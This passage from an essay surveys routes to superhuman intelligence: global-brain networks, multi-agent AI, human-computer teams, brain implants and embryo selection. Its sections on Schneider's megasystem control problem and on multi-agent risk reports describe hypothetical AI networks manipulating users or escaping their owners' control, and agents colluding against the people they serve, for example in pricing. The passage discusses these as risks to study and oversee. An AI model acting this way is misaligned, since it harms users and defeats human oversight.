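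The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote excitedly about the Internet of the time as an early stage of "a global Web mind". In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly described the world's computers as One Machine with "an emerging smartness in their collective". Yudkowsky would presumably have objected that calling the smartness "emerging" doesn't explain it.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) turned the idea into an argument with a much less cheerful conclusion. She begins with "hyperintelligent" AI, which includes both superintelligence and "savant" systems, such as chatbots that far outdo people in some respects and fall well short in others. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain by spreading through the Internet and connecting with the leading apps and search engines. People become part of this brain as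 nodes when they use their devices, giving it information and receiving feedback that changes what they do.

Schneider thinks that savant systems already exist and that social media users already serve as nodes. She is less sure that a global brain already exists, because it might have hidden capacities, but she considers one likely within five to ten years. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the claim she is least sure of. Without that claim, she has shown only that people and software influence each other, which few would deny.

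Her definition of a global brain is also broad. It covers both an autonomous system that forms its own goals and a "leashed" one that a company or government controls. The dangers would be very different, because with a leashed system people would mainly have to worry about whoever controlled it.

Schneider defines emergence more clearly than earlier writers. She means weak emergence, in which a system's behaviour follows from its parts but is unexpected given the principles that govern them. She adds that the parts lose freedom when the whole forms, as cells do in a body. She does not claim that the global brain would be conscious, and her argument doesn't require it, since a network could manipulate its users or escape its owners' control without any inner life.

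She calls the resulting difficulty the megasystem control problem. Companies test and correct their own chatbots, but different companies' systems will interact on the Internet, and no company or government has authority over all of them. Studying one chatbot to understand the whole would be like studying one bird to understand a flock. It might also be impossible to tell where a system ends, because several networks can use the same app for different purposes.

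This is a sensible worry, but her evidence for it is thin. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents, trained to beat each other at hide-and-seek, learned to hoard objects that gave them an advantage. The experiment shows that competition can produce tactics nobody programmed, but not that products from rival companies would combine into one system with goals of its own.

People also have a much smaller role in Schneider's network than in Vinge's, where millions of users supplied the intelligence. In her network, users supply data and attention, and a system that knows their weaknesses may be steering them.

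### Agents in place of people

AI safety researchers have since returned to networks, with AI agents in place of the people. These agents are programs that carry out tasks and can exchange messages with other programs. In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and several dozen co-authors published a report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds: conflict; miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in one another's way; and collusion, where agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. For instance, two pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without anyone having told them to.

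Hammond and his co-authors also identified seven factors that make such failures more likely. One of them, emergent agency, comes close to Vinge's idea. A group of agents might acquire abilities or goals that no single member has, and testing each agent separately would miss them. Hammond and his co-authors treat this possibility more systematically than Vinge did, but it remains much more speculative than price collusion, which researchers have already produced in simulated markets.

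In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argued that general, human-level abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) might first appear in a group of agents, each with limited skills, that pass work to one another. They called this a patchwork AGI and said that safety research mostly assumes a single system. One agent might search for documents, another write code and another check the results, while a fourth divides up the job. Adding an agent with a new skill could extend what the group can do.

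Replacing people with agents answers several of the old objections. Agents work quickly, and their number depends on computing power rather than the size of the human population. Companies can copy them or replace them all with a better model. The mechanism is no longer mysterious, because engineers can trace how agents assign tasks to each other, at least when the agents use channels the engineers know about. A gradual start could still lead to a sudden change if one new agent supplied a skill the others lacked, much as in Bostrom's story of the final ingredient.

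The new version has the same structure as Vinge's route: many limited minds, no obvious centre, and abilities that belong to the whole. It lacks the human majority, which was his main reason for hoping a group mind would be benign. It also weakens his claim that networks would be easier than AI, because every member is now an AI that somebody had to build.

The agents may also be too alike. Vinge's crowds were useful because their members knew different things, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes. Copies might also cooperate more easily than strangers, which would make collusion a greater danger even if the group is not especially clever.

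Tomašev and colleagues proposed keeping agents in controlled virtual economies, wholly or partly closed off from the real one, with market rules, records of each agent's reputation and human oversight. A company can do this with agents it runs itself, but it is much harder on the open Internet, where anyone can release an agent. Vinge had taken the Internet's anarchy as evidence of its potential, but that anarchy is also most of what makes a network of agents hard to supervise.

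## Why were humans joined to computers set aside?

Nick Bostrom was more sceptical of brain-computer interfaces than of networks. He expected organisations to keep improving gradually, but thought implants were unlikely ever to produce a superintelligence. He argued that surgery is dangerous, that the eyes and hands already do most of what an implant would do, and that the brain can process only a limited amount of information. Others have added that once the computer in a partnership is good enough, the human contributes nothing. This objection is the most serious because it applies even to someone using an ordinary laptop, and it is also the easiest to test.

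### What would an implant add?

Bostrom's point about surgery concerns healthy people, who would be taking on the risk of a hole in the skull to gain control of a cursor, which they already have. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept that risk.

The risk may be falling. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, put its first device into a patient in January 2024, and some of its threads then pulled back from his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes in that first implant worked. The company made changes, and the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious harm to anyone. But with only 21 people, the true rate of serious harm could still be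 as high as about 13%, which is far more than most healthy people would accept for a better way to control a computer.

Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant, such as Internet access, by using computers outside their bodies. He estimated that the retina sends out nearly ten million bits a second, about ten times what Vinge hoped to get by plugging into the optic nerve. The brain also already has a visual cortex to make sense of that data.

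The limit on thinking probably lies inside the brain. In 2024 the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act at a rate of only about ten. A fast typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, but each carries only about one bit of new information because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would also communicate with a computer through his implant at about ten bits a second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

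Their estimate covers only what people deliberately do. An implant might also pick up signals that people don't choose to send, such as a flash of recognition before they can put a name to a face. This is the best argument for a direct link, but a computer would have to do something useful with those signals, and no one has yet shown that using them would make a healthy person cleverer.

Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, he argued that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format to copy. With practice, a brain might learn to interpret another brain's signals, as children learn to read. But that would take a long time, and people can already share ideas by talking.

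One member of the reading group replied that Bostrom was looking at the wrong kind of interface. A soldier on a horse had an enormous military advantage without any physical link between their brains. Similarly, a person might use just a good screen to "ride" a fairly limited AI that has a huge memory and works very fast.

This reply drops implants but keeps much of Vinge's interface route, which included portable computers and better software. The analogy works because the rider knows where to go and the horse can run. If the horse also knew the way and fought better alone, the rider would only be a burden.

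### When did humans stop helping at chess?

Vinge had asked tournament organisers to admit teams of a human and a computer, to see whether a person could make a strong program "even better". In June 1998, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format, says that both used the program Fritz 5 and a database of earlier games.

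Playing with computer help, Kasparov and Topalov tied their six-game match 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The computers may therefore have helped Topalov more, though six games are too few to be sure. In many workplaces, too, weaker workers often gain the most from a tool that does what stronger workers can already do.

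León held these Advanced Chess matches until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won three years in a row and then lost the last match to Vladimir Kramnik. Because both sides had a person and a computer, the matches couldn't show whether the two together played better than a computer alone.

The freestyle chess tournaments that began in 2005 let anyone enter in any combination, including a program playing alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He thought that if both players had machines, a weak player with a better way of working could beat a strong one.

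The amateurs won by running several programs, learning which to trust in which kind of position, and looking harder when the programs disagreed. They did not need to find better moves than a grandmaster themselves. They were using the power of selection that Ashby had wanted to amplify, but with the roles reversed, since the computers proposed the moves and the people chose among them.

Suppose a person overrules the program in a fraction *d* of positions. In those positions, the person's move is the better one with probability *h*, and the program's is better with probability *m*. The team's rate of good choices then exceeds the program's by *d*(*h* − *m*). A poor player can therefore help an excellent program if the player knows when to overrule it. But as programs improve, *m* rises, and the positions where a person should overrule them become rarer and harder to recognise.

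By 2014 the advantage had shrunk. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that mixed teams won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle, while programs alone won 42. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each kind of entrant played.

Chess programs have improved greatly since then. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the best existing programs, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. By 2024 people had lost their role as partners to chess programs, and that year Stockfish's developers removed the last of the human-written rules it used to judge positions.

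On the usual rating scale, the best chess programs are now roughly 700 points above the best humans. A player that far behind should score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Computer and human ratings come from separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but there can't be many positions in which a person should overrule a program that strong.

The last place where a human might still contribute is correspondence chess, in which players may use programs and have days to think about each move. The American Jon Edwards won a world championship that way in 2022 and thought his own choices mattered. But nearly all top-level games now end in draws. When the programs on both sides rarely lose, a person who helps a little gets almost the same results as one who does nothing.

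Human partners clearly helped computers in 2005, gave them at most a modest advantage in 2014, and now add little or nothing in games at ordinary speeds, though no single tournament marks when they stopped helping. Vinge was right that a human and a computer together could be better than either alone, but the advantage lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years and ended because the computer improved.

Chess may exaggerate the problem, though, because its rules define winning and the players have no goals to set. In David Brin's picture, which Vinge liked, the human part supplies the wanting and the computer supplies the processing power. Chess shows only what happens to the human's share of the processing.

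### Do people and AI work better together?

Much ordinary work is less clearly defined than chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could check whether the pair did better than either did alone, which is the question that matters for Vinge's route.

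On average, the combination of human and computer did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An average pair would rank at about the 41st percentile of results for the better partner alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

But the pairs did much better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, which would put an average pair at about the 74th percentile of unaided people. An AI can therefore improve a person's results considerably even when the pair does worse than the AI would alone.

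Whether combining people with AI helped depended a good deal on which was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it (effect size 0.46), but adding people hurt when the AI was better (effect size −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, described a less successful case, in which people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone were right 55% of the time, but together they were right only 69% of the time. People would have got the same result by replacing the AI's answers with their own, at random, for about 22% of the reviews. A person who always deferred to the AI would have done better, but would then have had no clear role.

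The kind of task also mattered. Pairs showed a loss in performance on tasks that involved choosing between options, such as judging a review or making a diagnosis. They seemed to do better at creating things, such as text or images, where the effect size was 0.19. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of the experiments used anything like a modern chatbot. As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person made the results worse. People may learn when to trust AI as they get used to it, but learning to defer would only bring a pair up to the AI's own level, and the pair can exceed that level only if the person contributes knowledge the AI lacks.

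Experiments with newer systems have had similar results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it could have raised the doctors' scores by far more than it did.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found an even larger gap when 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to decide what might be wrong with an imaginary patient. In results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 35%. The users left out important details or chose badly among the possibilities the chatbot gave.

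The link between person and machine was the weak point here, but a faster link wouldn't obviously help. Someone who doesn't realise that a stiff neck matters won't mention it, even over a link that carries 100 bits a second. An interface that asked better questions might help a great deal. Vinge wanted this kind of symmetrical system, in which the program and the user guide each other, and engineers can build it without brain surgery.

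The evidence from creative and technical work is more encouraging. In 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. A person working with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two people without it. The experiment shows that AI improved people's work, but it did not test AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether the people were needed.

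AI's effect on programmers has been harder to measure. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably now faster with AI. It could not estimate the speedup reliably, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance is fairly good evidence that they found the tools useful, but the earlier study showed that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them.

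These studies can go out of date quickly. The models that Goh and Bean tested are now old, and a person may have less to add to a current one, or may find it easier to talk to. None of the experiments produced anything like a superhuman person, but most were too short to show what someone could become after years of practice with a good system. This matters if Engelbart was right that the largest gains come when people change their whole way of working.

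### How fast are brain implants in 2026?

If the ordinary interface is enough for most purposes, implants are worth having only if they are far faster. So far they have been developed for people who can't use the ordinary interface. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when US regulators allowed a larger trial for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the regulators have permitted only a trial and that the implant remains experimental.

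Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking someone to click targets in a grid. If the grid has 1,025 squares, each correct click counts as 10 bits, and each mistake cancels one correct click. Someone who makes 68 correct clicks a minute and no mistakes scores about 11.3 bits a second.

In a 2017 Stanford study of brain implants, the best of three participants controlled a cursor at 3.7 bits a second. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant had reached 11.32, the current record, though Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that this is the company's own figure and hard to compare with others. By Neuralink's reckoning, an able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10. Paralysed people can now move a cursor about as well as anyone else, which is a remarkable achievement, but the implant requires brain surgery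 and is only about as fast as a mouse.

Implants can also produce text. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Justin Jude and colleagues described an implant that lets people type by trying to move their fingers. According to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, each letter corresponds to a finger and a movement up, down or into a curl. A computer works out the letters from brain activity, and a language model then corrects the sentence. One of the two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. The other was less than half as fast, at 47 characters a minute, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*.

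Some of Neuralink's participants have typed 40 words a minute in a similar way. Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. A Stanford team reported 62 words a minute in 2023, although about one word in four was wrong. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation, in its own speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

The table lists these results beside Vinge's two figures, 100 bits per second for stroke patients and 1 Mbit per second through the optic nerve. The rates for text assume five characters per word and 5.6 bits per character, Ashby's generous figure. The brain's actual information rate is lower, because English is predictable and the language model fills in some of the text.

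| Measurement or aim | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Best cursor control in the 2017 Stanford study (Popular Science) | – | 3.7 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse (Tesla Mag) | – | 8–10 |
| Fastest participant in the 2026 typing trial (Mass General Brigham) | 22 | about 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record, 2026 (Łysoń) | – | 11.32 |
| Neuralink's fastest typing (Tesla North) | 40 | about 19 |
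| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | about 29 |
| Neuralink's aim for speech (Tesla North) | 140 | about 65 |
| Vinge's figure for stroke patients | – | 100 |
| Vinge's figure for the optic nerve | – | 1,000,000 |

Thirty-three years after Vinge's essay, implants have not reached even the modest data rate he thought would help stroke patients. They have still helped such patients, because people can do a lot with ten bits a second.

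The cursor record roughly tripled between 2017 and 2026, doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace it would reach 100 bits a second in about 2044 and 1 Mbit a second around 2118. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and a better device could easily beat that pace. Musk said in 2024 that he expected to exceed the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. But if Zheng and Meister are right, the record will soon stop rising even if electrodes improve.

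A rival company, Paradromics, claims more than 200 bits a second for its implant. It got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. This shows that the electrodes can carry a good deal of information, but it doesn't show how much a person could deliberately send through the same device, because the sheep were only hearing sounds, not trying to communicate.

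All of these measurements are also of signals leaving the brain, whereas Vinge's 1 Mbit a second was mainly for information going in. The nearest thing to his optic link is probably a retinal implant called PRIMA, which Frank Holz and colleagues tested in 38 people who had lost their central vision, many of whom could then read letters again. The chip has 378 pixels, so if each could switch on or off thirty times a second, it would deliver at most about 11,000 bits a second, which is around a hundredth of Vinge's figure and far less than a healthy eye delivers.

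The companies eventually want to go beyond medicine. Neuralink plans to explore implants for people who simply want to improve their minds or bodies, according to Contrary Research. Paradromics (2026) says its purpose is to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Vance, in *The Merge*, reports that people in Silicon Valley use "the merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. But the trials so far have tested whether people can regain abilities they lost, and no one has published a trial in which an implant made a healthy person more intelligent.

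### Who is doing the thinking?

Ordinary interfaces have amplified the abilities of a large part of humanity. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, through a keyboard or a microphone. Many can now write, program or translate things they could not have managed alone. Vinge correctly expected this kind of amplification, but the superhumanly intelligent user he thought it might lead to has not appeared, with or without an implant.

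An experiment in October 2026 suggests why the two may be far apart. Neuralink's engineers spent three days at the home of a man who had lost his speech and connected his implant to Grok, an AI made by Musk's company xAI. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, the man imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI carries it out on his computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that the system is a prototype tested with one person, and that Neuralink has not published its speed or accuracy.

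This is very close to Brin's division of labour, since the man supplies the wish and the computer does the work. The implant gives him back a great deal of independence, but a healthy person can type the same instructions to an AI, because they take only a few words. If the AI became good enough to do superhuman work, everyone who could instruct it would in a sense have superhuman abilities, and the implant would make very little difference. The interface route would then have reached its goal only because an awakened computer had already reached it.

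## Why did biological enhancement become a proposed remedy?

A person who works with a computer has less to add as the computer improves. Biological enhancement avoids this problem by improving the person's own thinking. Few writers on AI risk expected it to produce a superhuman intelligence before AI did, but several came to see smarter people as one of the better hopes for making AI safe.

Supporters of biological enhancement had reasons to regard enhanced people as allies. A child with unusually favourable genes for intelligence would still grow up with human affections and a human conscience. Nobody knows how to reliably give a machine decent motives, but most people develop them naturally. Enhanced children would also take years to grow up, giving others time to notice if something had gone wrong. They could eventually work on making AI safe, a problem that may be too hard for the researchers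 now trying to solve it.

Vinge had doubted that human motives would make enhanced people safer than machines, since a creature built from scratch might lack the human instinct for deadly competition. That is probably true of the best machine anyone could build, but it doesn't help much if the builders can't choose which machine they get. Human motives vary within a familiar range, and even the worst tyrants have generally wanted a world with people in it. Whether enhanced people or machines are safer therefore depends on how well engineers can control a machine's motives, and people who worry about AI mostly think that engineers can't yet do this.

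### What choosing an embryo can achieve

These writers paid particular attention to embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. They can then take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score. This score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

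Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. The expected gain from the best of *n* embryos is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

where *s* is the spread (the standard deviation) of genetic potential among one couple's embryos, in IQ points, and *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, *E*(*n*) is about 1.54. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which reproduces some of their results, they used a spread of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, above the average one.

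A spread of 7.5 is reasonable. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 across the population, or a variance of 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and the genetic variance among full siblings is half that of the population, the variance among embryos is 225 × ½ × ½, or about 56, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.5.

By the same formula, the best of two embryos gains 4.2 points, the best of 100 gains 18.8, and the best of 1,000 gains 24.3. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because each new embryo adds to it only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones.

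A gain of 11.5 points would move an average child to about the 78th percentile. This could make a large difference to that person's life, but it is nowhere near superhuman intelligence. It would also take decades to produce a researcher. A child whose parents chose the embryo in 2014, when the paper came out, would turn twenty in about 2035 and still need several years of research training.

### What the scores can actually predict

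The 11.5-point figure assumes that parents can read an embryo's genetic potential perfectly, but a real score explains only part of the variation in IQ. If it explains a fraction *r*² of the variance, the spread that parents can see shrinks to about 15 × √(*r*²/2).

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in intelligence. For that score, the formula gives a visible spread of 2.2 IQ points and a gain of 3.4 points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. To check such estimates, they simulated embryos by combining the genomes of random pairs of young Greek men, since the calculation does not depend on the parents' sex. The average gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from one round of IVF.

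These are averages, and any particular child could turn out very differently. In one of their examples, average parents choose among ten embryos using a better score, which explains 15% of the variance. They can expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. Karavani and colleagues also looked at large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

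American companies now sell such predictions. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for IQ among other traits. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that a customer of a rival, Nucleus Genomics, paid about $10,000 to have her embryos screened, although she said she mainly wanted a healthy baby. When Nucleus announced a new model in September 2026, its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too."

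Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who ignored the scores would get an average embryo, so the benefit of choosing the best is half as large, about 7 points. With five embryos it is about 5. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in underlying ability between siblings, which the formula converts to 7.1 points, so the company's figures are consistent with each other. If the claim is right, the gain has roughly doubled since 2019.

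It is less clear whether the claim is right. A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately identify the cleverest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening on patients. Nucleus also raised its figure to allow for the unreliability of the short reasoning test it used.

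*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, estimates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best possible predictor of this kind. *How to Make Superbabies* is much more enthusiastic but also estimates about 6, rising to only 11.5 with 200 embryos. Seven points is therefore somewhat optimistic, but sceptics and enthusiasts roughly agree on what selection can do.

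Real patients would gain less, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses for two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos with a 2016 score was expected to gain about 3 points, but the modeled gain was only 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

A small average gain can still matter at the extremes. If selection does add 7 points, selected children would be about four times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 145. But if parents selected only one child in fifty, the total number of such people in that generation would rise by about 6%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly thought that embryo selection alone might have significant, but probably not drastic, effects over fifty years.

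### Selecting many times before anyone is born

Something much closer to Vinge's superhuman intelligence might come from iterated embryo selection, which compresses many generations of breeding into a few years. Carl Shulman first described the technique in its present form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and choose the best.
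2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then implant the final embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom thought the second step might take six months or less. Ten generations could then take about five years, instead of about 250 through ordinary reproduction. Ten rounds would gain 115 points if each gained 11.5, or 70 if each gained 7, which is what Nucleus claims for a single choice.

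These sums are crude because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs, and a score developed on ordinary people may stop working for combinations of genes that no living person has. An IQ 115 points above average would also be hard to interpret, because probably none of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived reached it. But even a fraction of that gain would produce children cleverer than almost anyone alive.

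The main thing missing is a reliable way to make human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Researchers have made mouse sperm and eggs this way. In 2025 a group in Oregon made egg-like cells from human skin cells by a different method, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI head Sam Altman that is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. This work is still at an early stage.

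Eggs alone would not be enough because, as Gwern points out, iterated selection requires control of the whole cycle, from stem cell to egg or sperm to embryo and back, over many generations. He guessed that this was more than ten years away and that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. He also warned that it may never happen, citing human cloning, which people once expected soon but nobody is known to have done.

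Repeated crossing among a few families would cause inbreeding, so scientists would probably need many donors. The resulting children might have little genetic connection to the parents who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could make the technique less appealing.

Large changes also weaken the argument that enhanced people would keep human motives. Carmi Lab notes that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with a greater risk of anorexia and autism. One round of selection would change other traits only slightly, but ten rounds might alter a person's temperament in ways nobody intended. Mild enhancement is therefore more likely to leave people recognisably human, but less likely to help with a problem that very clever people have already failed to solve.

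### From racing AI to halting it

Vinge thought it was easier to build on the brain than to start from nothing. Yudkowsky disagreed in his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. By analogy, he said, it is easier to build an airliner from scratch than to enlarge a bird to the same size, even though a bird can already fly.

The analogy is a stronger argument against large improvements than against small ones, since breeders can produce a somewhat bigger bird. But small improvements would matter only if they came early enough and helped the right people.

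In *New Paper* (2013), a post about Shulman and Bostrom's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that iterated selection and brain emulation, but perhaps no other form of amplification, might be powerful enough to change the odds of getting safe AI before dangerous AI. MIRI did not know whether iterated selection would improve or worsen those odds. Smarter people might be wiser and more likely to get safe AI right, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner.

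MIRI worried that researchers can divide up the work of building AI more easily than that of making it safe. A thousand extra researchers could each improve a different part of an AI system, but they would help less with a problem that needs a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before. A smarter population could therefore speed up both kinds of work and still leave safety further behind.

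Timing was an even greater difficulty. An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will be a twenty-year-old in 2047. Anyone who expects superhuman AI before then can't rely on that child to make it safe. People who took this objection seriously could either give up on enhancement or try to stop AI long enough for enhancement to work. Yudkowsky chose the second option.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and in interviews that spring he suggested using the time to make people smarter. In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares both thought humanity should not try to solve AI alignment at its present level of ability. They wanted to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them, and have the enhanced people solve it.

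Later in 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, surveyed possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He considered brain emulation, gene editing in adults, links between brains, brain tissue transplants, and genetic changes made before birth. He thought the last was the most promising. A treatment for adults would save about twenty years of waiting, but it would have to change a very large number of cells in an already developed brain, whereas a change to an embryo reaches every cell as the child grows.

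Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) brought the proposal to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to agree to stop work on superhuman AI, and they suggest human enhancement as a possible way forward after that. They think the people who solve the problem would have to be clever enough to recognise when their own plans would not work.

If iterated selection took ten years to develop and the first children needed twenty-five years to grow up and train, such a halt would have to last at least thirty-five years. Governments would have to keep enforcing it as computers became cheaper, including against the enhanced people themselves, some of whom might prefer to build AI in secret.

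This plan depends mainly on the halt, which would prevent the danger for as long as it held, whether or not anyone became smarter. Enhancement gives the halt a possible end, which matters because governments may be more willing to accept a long delay than a permanent ban. But someone who thinks a long halt is impossible has little reason to expect enhancement to arrive in time.

### Whose children, and for what purpose?

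The rich would probably be the first to use enhancement. City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. The Live Science opinion piece *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns of a society of genetic haves and have-nots.

Lower prices, or even free screening paid for by the government, would not remove all of the inequality, because the scores work less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Researchers developed them mostly on Europeans. Live Science adds that the scores also pick up some non-biological effects, since people with similar genes often live in similar places and circumstances. Ancestry, as well as wealth, could help determine who joins the enhanced elite that Vinge feared.

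Embryo selection also recalls the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. The bioethicist Sparrow (2013) used the word "eugenics" for repeated selection in the laboratory in *In vitro eugenics*, because it would be the deliberate breeding of human beings. Supporters can fairly reply that parents would choose freely and nobody would be stopped from having children.

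This reply works less well for the plan to make AI safe. Parents who want a clever child usually want the child to have a good life, whereas this programme would create clever children to solve a particular problem. The children might grow up to prefer music, and it would be wrong to make them work on AI instead. The organisers would have to create many more people than they needed and hope that enough of them were interested.

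### Would cleverer people be wiser?

Some of the cleverest people in the world already build the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. They disagree about the danger, so intelligence alone is evidently not enough to settle the question. A generation with more people like them might contain more who could make AI safe, but also more who could make it powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a particular kind of intelligence, the ability to see that a plan will fail before trying it. Nucleus's score predicts results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. People who do well on such a test may also be somewhat better at judging their own plans, but the examiners already know the test's answers. Someone working on superhuman AI would have to judge a plan that nobody had tried, perhaps while colleagues and investors wanted it to succeed. No one has shown that selecting embryos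 by this score would produce people who are good at judging such plans.

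## Why did the lone computer remain?

Doubts about networks, implants and enhanced embryos explain why writers on AI risk stopped expecting those routes to produce superhuman intelligence first. But these writers could easily have doubted the fourth route, the awakened computer, as well, so the doubts don't explain why it remained. The doubts also don't explain why people usually imagined a single computer, even though engineers can copy any program they can write.

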